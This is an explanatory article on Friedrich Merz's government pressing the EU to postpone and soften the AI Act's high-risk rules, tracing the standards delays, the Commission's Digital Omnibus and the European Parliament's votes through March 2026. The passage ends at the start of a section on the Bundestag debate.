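# Friedrich Merz's government and the push to delay the EU AI Act

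## What the AI Act required, and by when

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to start later, in stages up to August 2027. In 2025 the German government under Chancellor Friedrich Merz asked the EU to postpone and loosen parts of the law, especially the duties for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The EU granted some of these requests in an amending law of July 2026. The dispute was partly about dates and partly about whether the AI Act should cover AI inside machines, which already have their own safety law.

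### Risk categories

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation. It treats an AI system much as older EU laws treat a toy or a lift. The maker has to ensure it is safe before selling it, and has to do more if the risk is greater. According to Smuha, legislators wanted to close gaps in existing law where AI could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and feared that member states would each write their own AI rules and split the single market.

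The Act bans some practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, according to the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems only if they meet a long list of duties. Some other systems have only transparency duties, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a synthetic image. All other systems face no new requirements.

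A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that can do many different tasks. The Commission's first draft, from 2021, did not cover them, and legislators added them after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Providers of these models must document them, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", have further duties such as adversarial testing and incident reporting. Fines for the most serious breaches of the Act can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

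### A hiring program and a robot cell

The AI Act classifies a stand-alone system as high-risk based on its use. *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists these uses under eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Recruitment is listed under employment, in point 4(a).

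The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, describes a program that reads CVs and other data, compares them with the job description or with past hiring decisions, and produces scores and a "top 5" list. The Commission counts it as high-risk, even though a recruiter can overrule it, because the scores are a primary input to the decision and could rank women or candidates with disabilities lower, for example. Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task such as scheduling interviews. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, and a program that scores applicants on their CVs would usually be profiling them.

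AI in products is classed as high-risk by a different route, through Annex I, which lists existing EU safety laws for machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and other goods. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* sets out two conditions that must both be met. The AI must be a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product's conformity before it goes on sale.

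The Commission's example of a safety component in machinery is a camera system that monitors the area where an industrial robot works and slows or stops the robot when a person steps in. It qualifies because its purpose is to prevent injury. The original Act also counted any component whose failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. AI that checks the finish on a car door would normally meet neither test.

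The Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines, lets the makers of certain machines skip the outside assessor if they follow harmonised standards (technical specifications from the European standards bodies). This makes it unclear whether such machines are still "required" to undergo outside assessment under Article 6(1). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat them as meeting that condition, so the maker may choose the procedure but not the risk class. The draft relies on a recital in the EU's toy safety law that takes the same position on toys. A machine builder could argue for the narrower reading from the wording of Article 6 alone, but the Commission's view makes it harder to escape the Act by picking a lighter procedure.

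Annex I also has two sections. The high-risk requirements apply in full to products in Section A, which then included machines. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly to products in Section B, which include cars and aircraft. Moving a product from Section A to Section B therefore takes it out of most of the Act, which matters a good deal for the later dispute.

### What a provider has to do

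The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Under Article 25, a manufacturer that buys a camera system and sells it as part of a robot cell under its own brand also counts as the provider, even if it wrote none of the software.

Articles 8 to 17 contain the main duties. The provider must manage risks for as long as the system is in use. It must identify foreseeable risks, estimate them for normal use and likely misuse, include any risks found by monitoring after the sale, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must examine them for bias. This is probably the duty that matters most for the hiring program, since a model trained on a firm's past decisions can learn whom the firm used to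 turn down. The system must log events automatically, come with instructions that state its accuracy and limits, and allow a person to overrule or stop it. The provider also needs a quality management system and must keep technical documentation for ten years.

The maker must then show that it has met these requirements, and the procedure differs between the two examples. Under Article 43, the maker of the hiring program assesses its own compliance. It signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. The maker of the robot cell follows the assessment procedure in the Machinery Regulation, which must also cover the AI requirements. If that regulation lets the maker opt out of outside assessment, it may do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitutes written by the Commission, covering all the AI requirements.

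The Act tries to limit double paperwork. A manufacturer may include its AI risk management and testing in the procedures it already follows under product law, and it draws up one technical file instead of two. The European Commission argues in its draft guidelines that this avoids any duplication, but German manufacturers disagreed.

Users also have duties. An employer that ranks applicants with the program must assign a competent person to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is being used. Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must write down who is likely to be affected, how those people could be harmed and what happens if they are. A city administration hiring clerks with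 the program would need an assessment, but a private carmaker would not.

### The original timetable

Article 113, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces, spread the start over two and a half years.

| Date | What was to begin |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions, and a duty to train staff in "AI literacy" |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; deadline for member states to name their supervisory authorities |
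| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duties for Annex III systems such as the hiring program |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for Annex I systems such as the camera in the robot cell |

The prohibitions and the duties for general-purpose models started on time. The amending law later postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

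### Harmonised standards, and why they were late

The requirements for high-risk systems are broad. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", for example, but no article sets a figure. Harmonised standards are meant to provide the missing detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission asks the European standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC, for standards, and their experts draft the specifications. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that thinks the system breaks the law has to prove it. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

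The drafting committee described the schedule to national officials in a presentation, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, a year before the Act's text was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. The experts therefore began work before the requirements were settled. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays, as the European Commission noted in a renewed request adopted in the second quarter of 2025. The new deadline was August 2026, the same month the duties for Annex III systems were to begin. By September 2025 the committee was projecting its first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026, after which the Commission would still have to review them. Even without further delays, providers of hiring software would almost certainly have faced the duties before they had a full set of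 standards to rely on.

In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their work. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and allowed a standard to skip the final vote if its public consultation went well. The target was the fourth quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus.

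In its presentation, the committee attributed the slow progress on the standards to the technical difficulty of the work, which was the first of its kind, and to the need for agreement among companies, researchers, consumer groups and NGOs from more than 20 countries. Many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and writes about AI standards, also cited limited resources and a timeline that was tight from the start. In a later post, he described heated debates over working methods and participation rules. Kai Zenner, head of staff to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, in June 2025 that Voss and others had warned during the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short.

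A company can still sell its product without a standard, but it has to decide for itself what "sufficiently representative" data means for a hiring program and document its method, without knowing whether a regulator will agree. A large software firm can pay lawyers to do this, while a small one may struggle, or may have to redo the work if the eventual standard requires something different. Without standards for the AI requirements, the maker of the robot cell cannot use the option to skip the outside assessor.

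As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", with the same presumption of conformity, when standards are late and none is likely within a reasonable time. But the Commission was also late. Its guidelines for companies on which systems count as high-risk were due by 2 February 2026, and in May it was still consulting on a draft.

Parliament and Council eventually accepted the argument. In the preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), they state that late standards and late national authorities had made compliance heavier than expected. This seems a good reason to move the dates but a much weaker reason to cut the duties themselves, since a standard that arrives late can still be followed. The distinction matters for what Berlin went on to request.

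### How the EU changes a law

A national government cannot suspend an EU regulation or formally propose amending one. Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, only the Commission can make a proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member states' governments, then each adopt a position. Their negotiators work out a joint text with the Commission in talks known as a trilogue, and both institutions must approve it. In the Council, a proposal like this one needs the support of 55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany has influence as the largest member, but it needs the support of other governments.

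The AI Act itself took about three years to pass. The Commission published its draft in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, the Council agreed its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, the two reached an informal deal in December 2023, and the final votes followed in March and May 2024. Changing a few dates is quicker than rewriting duties, as Zenner pointed out to IAPP, but it has to go through the same steps. People in Brussels call such a change "stopping the clock". For the hiring program, the change had to take effect before 2 August 2026, or the duties would begin even if negotiations were still under way.

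### The new government in Berlin

Merz took office in May 2025 at the head of a coalition of the centre-right Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU) and the centre-left Social Democrats (SPD). The coalition set up Germany's first stand-alone digital ministry, the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation. Merz appointed Karsten Wildberger, who had run the electronics retail group Ceconomy, to lead it.

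The coalition agreement promised to make Germany an "AI nation". CMS's *AI in the 2025 coalition agreement* highlights plans for a national computing centre with at least 100,000 graphics processors and for test sites where companies can try out AI under real conditions. On the AI Act, CMS reports that the parties wanted to reduce its burdens on business, implement it with minimal bureaucracy, and avoid splitting its supervision among many authorities. CMS does not list a postponement among these aims, and the German calls for one came after the government had taken office. The government could largely keep its promise about implementation by itself, by deciding who would supervise the Act in Germany and how, but lightening the Act's duties required changes at EU level.

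Germany was also slow to act at home. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, but Merz did not send the German bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, until 13 February 2026. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) makes the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecoms and energy, the main supervisor. The existing product safety authorities remain responsible for machines, and the financial regulator for banks and insurers. In the covering letter, Merz called the bill especially urgent because Germany had missed the deadline and risked EU infringement proceedings, and because companies needed to know which authority they would deal with.

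## May to November 2025: the German government asks for a one-year delay

### Early calls for a pause

The idea of a delay came from outside the Merz government. In May 2025, the month it took office, press reports suggested that the European Commission might postpone parts of the AI Act, according to *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act’s entry into application* (2025), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper. Poland, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, was leading a separate initiative. It reportedly wanted to pause the Act until the technical standards were available, widen the exemptions for small and medium-sized firms, and exempt some simple AI systems from outside assessment. Bavaria's digital minister, Fabian Mehring, also called for a moratorium that month. In a later press release from the Bavarian state government (Bayerische Staatsregierung), he said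 he had been the first in Germany to do so publicly.

Karsten Wildberger, the federal digital minister, discussed the Act's implementation in late May at re:publica, a conference on digital society in Berlin. He wanted companies to have more time to implement the Act and thought some of its provisions were already outdated, according to Table.Media's *AI Act: Wildberger discusses implementation pause* (2025). A delay alone would not resolve the second complaint. Wildberger also told Table.Media that he wanted a "lean" German implementing law in cabinet as soon as possible.

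At a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers in Luxembourg on 6 June, Wildberger said that Germany was "very open" to reviewing an extension of the deadlines, because companies still lacked the standards they needed to comply, Table.Media reported. Two others went further. Jan Kavalírek, a Czech deputy minister, wanted a two-year delay for everything that had not yet started, and Caroline Stage Olsen, Denmark's digital minister, called for a general moratorium on new digital rules, according to heise online's *AI Regulation*. Spain's minister, Óscar López, supported simplification but not deregulation. "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks," he said, as quoted in Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*.

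Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, said in Luxembourg that the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were late, but that discussing a delay was making companies less willing to prepare. Kai Zenner, the parliamentary aide who had criticised the original deadlines, told Andrews that the Commission was "heavily divided".

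The newspaper Handelsblatt, citing government sources, reported that the coalition wanted a moratorium on implementing the Act, according to osna.fm's *AI Regulation Delay Looming for Europe*. This was a stronger position than the one Wildberger took in Luxembourg. A senior official justified it by saying that the Code of Practice, a set of guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, had not yet appeared. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, so the Handelsblatt report must be older than that.

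The official's reason concerned the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to start in August 2025, and had little to do with hiring programs or robot cells. American technology companies were pressing for a delay of those duties too. Their association, the CCIA, asked the Commission for more time on 5 June and urged EU heads of government on 25 June to obtain a "stop-the-clock", as Table.Media reported. The EU kept the August date. By October, the German government was asking for a delay only for high-risk systems, where the argument about missing standards was much stronger.

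### The October paper

The Commission was by then preparing its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Its consultation ran until 14 October and received 419 responses, 37 percent from trade associations and 25 percent from companies, according to the law firm Heuking (2025). In late October the German government sent a list of requests to the Commission and the other member states. Heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* reports that the list ran to more than ten pages and followed weeks of intensive negotiation inside the government, but does not say which ministries disagreed.

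Early reports differed on whose paper this was. On 29 October, Bertuzzi (2025), in *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act*, described it as a draft by Wildberger's ministry. A day later, Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2025) attributed it to the German government. In a statement to the Bundesrat the following April, the government cited the October paper as its own position (Bundesregierung, 2026). The paper therefore committed the Social Democrats in the cabinet as well as Merz's party, at least formally.

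The main request was to start the duties for high-risk systems a year later. The maker of the hiring program would have had until 2 August 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The maker of the robot cell, whose duties were to start later anyway, would have had until August 2028. Even then, because the standards were expected at the end of 2026 at the earliest, the maker of the hiring program would have had well under a year to apply them all.

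German industry had asked for more. In *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) proposed postponing or easing EU digital laws until 36 months after the relevant standards were available. Another industry submission, *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus*, asked for at least 24 months for the high-risk rules. The Bavarian state government wanted an immediate moratorium, with no end date, until the Act's "central defects" had been fixed. Mehring repeated his own call for a moratorium on 7 November in the Bavarian digital ministry's *Mehring fordert Moratorium für den AI Act* (2025). The delay Berlin requested was moderate by comparison, but its other requests would have changed the duties themselves.

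The government wanted to delete the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 without replacing it, so a city administration that uses the hiring program would no longer have needed one. In its April statement, the government argued that the data protection impact assessment is enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already requires that assessment for risky uses of personal data. A city that profiles applicants would normally need the GDPR assessment anyway, and Article 27 lets it build on that work. But Article 27 also makes the city notify the supervisory authority of the results, whereas the GDPR requires it to consult the data protection authority only if a high risk remains after safeguards. Without Article 27, the authorities would therefore know less about the risks that public bodies had found.

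The government wanted to extend Article 63(1) to small and medium-sized firms with up to 249 employees and 50 million euros in turnover. The rule lets a firm simplify parts of its quality management system but leaves all other requirements in place. So far it covers only microenterprises, those with fewer than 10 employees and no more than 2 million euros in turnover. Under the proposal, a hiring-software firm with 100 employees could have kept simpler internal procedures, but it would still have had to examine its training data for bias and write the technical documentation. heise online warns that the change would free 99 percent of EU companies from many of the Act's obligations, which looks overstated because the rule only affects quality management. It also makes the fair point that a digital company can have a large impact with few staff.

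The government also wanted the Act's research exemption to cover real-world use. The exemption applies to research and development before a system goes on the market, but not to tests in real-world conditions. Under Article 60, a company that wants to try out its hiring program on real applicants must submit a test plan to the authority and generally obtain the applicants' consent. The change would have made such trials easier for the company, but applicants would have lost these protections while the program was still unproven. heise online warns of a "complete erosion" of the rules, arguing that training an AI model always counts as research and development and that any company can use the exemption. Whether that is right would depend on the wording. If the exemption still ended when the system went on sale, commercial products would remain covered.

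The government also wanted to change the test for which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. The government wanted criteria that go beyond computing power, though heise online does not report which ones. Such a change could remove the extra duties for mediocre models trained with a great deal of computing power, or extend them to very capable models trained with less. The Act already lets the Commission consider other criteria, such as the number of users, when it designates a model individually, so in practice the change would probably affect the automatic threshold.

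The remaining requests on the AI Act were more technical. The government wanted terms such as "placing on the market" to mean the same thing in the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, and it wanted the bodies that already certify products to assess the AI in them too, according to Bertuzzi. heise online does not list a request to take machines out of the Act altogether. Some in industry were already asking for that, but the government took up the argument only later. The industry submission that sought 24 months also proposed moving all the product laws in Section A of Annex I to the lighter regime of Section B.

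### Merz's speeches and the Berlin summit

While Wildberger and his ministry were asking for specific changes, Merz spoke about regulation in general in two October speeches, neither of which mentioned the AI Act. In *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim Spatenstich für den Innovationspark Künstliche Intelligenz*, given on 21 October at the groundbreaking of an AI business park in Heilbronn, Merz (2025) named four obstacles to bringing new products to market in Germany: slow permits, overly complex regulation, too little venture capital, and high taxes and contributions. In *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz zum Auftakt der Hightech-Agenda Deutschland*, given on 29 October at the launch of the government's research and technology programme, Merz (2025) complained that decades of unchecked bureaucracy in Germany and Europe were holding back the country's best minds, and said that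 innovation needs room for trial and error.

In the second speech Merz also described a letter he had handed to the Commission at the previous week's summit of EU leaders. Twenty other member states had signed it. They wanted the EU to overhaul how it regulates under the motto "review, reduce, restrain", and they based this on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. With Germany, 21 of 27 governments backed the letter, so most of Merz's colleagues supported the direction in which he was pushing. But the letter, as he described it, was about EU regulation as a whole, so it does not show that all 21 wanted to delay the AI Act.

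Merz came closer to an explicit position on 18 November, when Germany and France hosted a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin. Virkkunen and ministers from 23 member states attended, according to the Bundesregierung's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* (2025). heise online's *Sovereignty Summit* reported that Merz and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, both welcomed postponing the high-risk rules by one year, to 2027. Merz also said he wanted to put data security ahead of data protection. AFP's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025) describes a broader pledge by the two leaders to ease rules for the digital sector.

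The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the conference that both governments supported a twelve-month delay, according to Brandstätter (2025), in *12-month delay for EU AI Act’s high-risk regime*. France's support mattered in the Council because France and Germany together have about a third of the EU's population. CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause* lists Sweden and Czechia as other supporters of a delay, and Spain and the Netherlands as opponents.

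France agreed with Germany on the AI Act's dates but still supported other digital regulation. Its economy minister, Roland Lescure, called at the summit for enforcing the EU's rules for large online platforms and for favouring European suppliers in public procurement, priorities that Wildberger did not share to the same degree, according to heise online's *European Digital Summit*.

By then the Commission had already drafted its own delay. *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025) reports that a leaked version of the omnibus moved the start date for uses such as CV screening and loan decisions from August 2026 to December 2027. This sixteen-month delay was four months longer than Germany and France wanted. The summit therefore cannot have persuaded the Commission to propose a delay, but it showed that the proposal would have powerful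 supporters in the Council. The October paper may have had some influence on the draft, but the Commission had been considering a pause since May, and Poland and Czechia had called for one before Germany settled on twelve months.

### The case for a delay

The best argument for a delay was that the standards were late. In a 14 October paper on the problems of AI start-ups and small firms, the European AI Forum (2025) noted that even if the standards arrived in the first half of 2026, providers would have only a couple of months to apply them before August. The argument is easy to check against the timetable, but it is not relevant to the German requests about impact assessments or research.

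Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) gathered more detailed evidence for *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* through 15 online interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. They chose participants from a wide range of organisations, including banks, carmakers, medical software firms and civil society groups. Companies called the deadlines "impractical" or "simply not feasible", and estimated that some standards would take at least twelve months to implement. About 35 standardisation projects were under way at the time.

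Hacker and colleagues proposed that the high-risk rules apply from August 2027, as the German government wanted, with enforcement starting only in August 2028. They also suggested sparing small and medium-sized firms from enforcement until the standards were finished, either instead of the general delay in enforcement or in addition to it. Civil society groups in the study also preferred a moratorium for small firms, because they feared a general extension would reopen the whole Act.

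The study had links to the industry. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned it. The German AI Association supported it and opened its network for the interviews and workshop, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *How the AI Act can be simplified without losing its protective effect*. Robert Kilian, one of the three authors, sits on the association's board, according to KI Bundesverband's *Digital Omnibus stärkt europäische KI-Unternehmen* (2025). These links don't make the findings wrong, and the study quotes critics of a delay at some length. But 15 hand-picked interviews can show what kinds of problems companies have, not how many companies have them or how much the problems cost. The Bertelsmann Stiftung published the study on 30 October, after Bertuzzi had reported the German requests, so the government could not have relied on the published version when it drew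 them up.

Some of the findings fit poorly with Berlin's list. The participants were broadly positive about the AI Act, and Hacker and colleagues concluded that the Act "itself is not the main obstacle". Companies struggled more with its overlap with other EU laws, which a delay would not change. The researchers argued that it makes little sense to single out banks and insurers for the fundamental rights impact assessment, and that the duty should apply to all private users or to none. Exempting all private users would still have left the duty in place for public bodies such as the city administration. The researchers also wanted to tighten the Act in places, for example by restricting the police's use of facial recognition on recorded footage.

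Legal uncertainty was another common argument. Le Hénanff said at the summit that the Act came with "too many uncertainties" and that these were slowing innovation. Some companies in the study said they avoided high-risk systems, even when this cost them business, and others described hesitant customers and investors. But talk of a delay also creates uncertainty, as Virkkunen had said in June, and is hardest on companies that prepare early. Maria Zerhusen of the company Empion told Hacker and colleagues that those who took the rules seriously were "at a clear disadvantage", because others ignored them while there was no authority to enforce them. The German government was partly responsible for this in Germany, because it had not yet named its authorities.

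Merz and Le Hénanff both pointed to competition from the United States and China. The AI Act applies to anyone who sells a high-risk system in the EU, so an American provider of hiring software gets the same extra year as a German one, which weakens this argument. The duties may still burden European companies more, which tend to be smaller and to depend more on the European market. Participants in the study worried that customers were turning to large providers because they expected those providers to comply better. That is a stronger reason to help small firms, as the October paper also proposed, than to postpone the rules for everyone. Hacker and colleagues give no estimate of how much investment or business Europe had lost because of the Act.

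Wildberger made a more fundamental argument at the summit, saying he preferred to "learn by mistakes" rather than exclude every risk in advance. "Let's first build the products," he said, and then look closely at whether they are safe. This is an objection to the Act's checks before sale, and a one-year delay would not resolve it, because the same checks would apply in 2027. The argument also depends on mistakes being noticed. If the camera in the robot cell fails to detect a worker, people will notice, and the Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to guard against that in any case. But an applicant whom the hiring program ranks too low may never find out why she was rejected. The duties that Berlin wanted to postpone included the employer's duty to tell her that it uses such a program.

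## November 2025 to March 2026: the Commission's proposal and its opponents

### A start date that depended on the standards

The Commission published its Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, the day after the Berlin summit. One part of the package, the AI omnibus, amends the AI Act. The European Commission's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2025) mainly cites delays as the reason for reopening such a recent law. Companies had no harmonised standards for high-risk systems, and member states were slow to name their authorities and the bodies that assess products.

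Under the original Act, the high-risk duties started on a fixed date. The Commission wanted them to start after it had adopted a decision confirming that companies had enough help to comply, in the form of standards, common specifications or guidelines. The duties would then begin six months after the decision for Annex III systems, as PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* describes, and twelve months after it for Annex I systems. If the decision came too late or never came, the duties would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

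For the maker of the hiring program, the start date would have depended on the Commission's decision as follows:

| Date of the Commission's decision | Start of the duties | Delay from 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | 15 June 2027 | about 10 months |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 13 months |
| 2 June 2027 or later, or no decision | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |

The drafting committee expected its first standards in late 2026, so even the case in the first row was possible. The duties would then have started seven weeks earlier than Berlin had requested. For the maker of the robot cell, they could have started in December 2027, only four months later than under the original Act, or at the latest in August 2028, the date Berlin wanted.

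The mechanism fitted the problem better than a flat extension, because it postponed the duties only while the help for companies was missing. But six months was short, because companies expected to need at least twelve to implement some standards.

### What the Commission took from Berlin's list

The Commission also proposed changing the duties themselves. Companies would no longer have to train their staff in AI literacy, a duty that had applied since February 2025. The Commission and the member states would promote such training instead, although users of high-risk systems would still have to train the people who oversee those systems. Firms too large to count as small or medium-sized but with fewer than 750 employees ("small mid-caps") would get some of the relief that smaller firms already had, including simpler technical documentation.

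Under the proposal, providers would also no longer have to register a system in the EU database if it fell under an Annex III heading but they considered it exempt, as they might with a tool that only schedules interviews. They would still have to write down their reasons, but without the database entry, authorities would find it harder to notice a company that had wrongly exempted itself.

The Commission also wanted to let providers of all AI systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The Act already allowed this for high-risk systems. The Commission's AI Office would take over supervision of many systems based on general-purpose models or built into very large online platforms.

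| What Berlin requested in October 2025 | What the Commission proposed |
|---|---|
| High-risk duties one year later | A conditional delay of up to 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I |
| No fundamental rights impact assessment | Assessment stays; guidelines with a template |
| Simpler quality management for firms with up to 249 employees | Yes, and for small mid-caps too |
| Research exemption to cover real-world use | Guidelines on the exemption; more room for supervised real-world tests |
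| New criteria for "systemic risk" | No change |
| Same terms in the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation | Guidelines on how the two laws interact |

The German government therefore got the delay and the help for small firms that it wanted, but not the deletion of Article 27. It was not satisfied, and later wrote that it had consistently pressed the EU institutions to be more ambitious.

### The savings estimate and the missing impact assessment

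The Commission estimated that the AI omnibus could save about 297 to 433 million euros, and called this a first estimate. The figure comes from a staff working document, which draws on existing data, the consultations and, in many cases, the impact assessments made for the AI Act. It covers the whole proposal, so it does not show how much the delay alone would save companies. It also does not account for possible harm to people whose protection under the Act would be delayed.

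The Commission did not carry out a new impact assessment, which normally compares several policy options. It argued that the changes were technical and that there were no options worth comparing. The Bundesrat's labour and social affairs committee disagreed, and in the *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026) it recommended stating that the changes go far beyond technical adjustments. It wanted an assessment of their effects on fundamental rights, safety at work, gender equality and discrimination.

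The committee's argument is stronger. The Commission had other options, such as fixed dates or the later start of enforcement that Hacker and colleagues had proposed. Ending the registration of exempt systems is also a policy choice, because it saves companies work and takes information away from the authorities. The Commission could have defended itself better by arguing that the original duties might have begun before a full assessment was finished.

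### The European Parliament chooses fixed dates

On the eve of the proposal's publication, Armangau and Genovese reported that members of several groups in the Parliament, including The Left and the liberal Renew group, had signalled that they would vote against it. Some anonymous MEPs feared that the Commission was opening a "pandora's box" and would mainly help large American technology companies, which they accused of stalling on compliance while spending more than ever on lobbying. Three NGOs wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, that the changes went "far beyond mere simplification". Their letter attacked the planned changes to data protection law as well as the delay.

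The worry about American companies was partly justified. The proposal would extend the deadline for providers of generative AI to mark synthetic images, video and text to February 2027, and many of the largest providers are American. But the Commission did not propose to postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which apply to the same companies and had started in August 2025. These companies would also be too large for the small mid-cap relief. The delay for high-risk systems would help both American and European providers.

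The complaint about foot-dragging applies to European firms too. Suppose one maker of hiring software spent 2025 documenting its training data while a competitor did nothing. The delay lets the competitor put off the same work for up to sixteen months. Supporters of a delay can reply that the first firm's work is not wasted, because the duties remain, and that nobody could prepare fully without standards. This is a fair defence of one postponement, but if companies come to expect a second, they have little reason to prepare early.

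Two European Parliament committees handled the proposal jointly, each with a rapporteur to draft the Parliament's position and negotiate it with the other groups. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), was rapporteur for the internal market committee, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, for the civil liberties committee. PPC Land reported that both rapporteurs opposed the Commission's movable start date. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* quotes Kokalari as wanting "predictable, stop-the-clock, simplified rules".

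Under the Commission's plan, the maker of the hiring program would have learned its deadline only six months in advance, so it would have been hard to schedule an audit or promise customers a compliant version. The Parliament therefore wanted the duties to start on the latest dates in the Commission's plan, 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. This gave companies certainty and took nothing from them, but job applicants lost the chance of an earlier start in the summer of 2027. Fixed dates also do not solve the original problem if the standards are late again.

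The committees adopted this position on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The vote allowed negotiations with the Council to begin.

The size of the majority overstates MEPs' enthusiasm for the delay, because they voted on a package that also included a new ban on "nudifier" systems, which create sexually explicit images of real people without their consent. McNamara stressed this ban when he described the compromise as acceptable to "at least the centrist parties". MEPs also wanted providers to start marking synthetic content by 2 November 2026, three months earlier than the Commission had proposed, and to use sensitive data to counter bias only when strictly necessary.

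Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* summarises the objections the groups raised in the June debate on the final compromise. The Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the conservative ECR group, objected that the changes did too little to simplify the law and support AI development. Renew and two groups further to the right, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations, also wanted more simplification. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) later made a similar criticism in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real" and arguing that the EU had only bought time.

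The Greens and The Left had both criticised the reopening of the Act. In June, however, 35 of 46 Greens supported the compromise, while 31 of 41 voting members of The Left opposed it, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The Greens had welcomed the ban on nudifier systems, which may explain part of their support.

The Parliament's March position suited the German government on several points. The delay was at least as long as Germany had requested, and MEPs backed the relief for small mid-caps. They also wanted lighter AI Act duties for products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and medical devices. This went further than Germany's October list and became the main dispute of the following months. According to the German government, the Parliament's position also largely matched Germany's wish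 to drop the fundamental rights impact assessment, although this does not appear in either of the Parliament's press releases.

### The Bundestag debates a late law

On 20 March 2026, between the two votes in the European Parliament, the Bundestag held its first debate on the German law implementing the AI Act. By then, Germany was more than seven months late in naming its authorities, while asking for more time for companies, partly because the conditions for compliance were missing.

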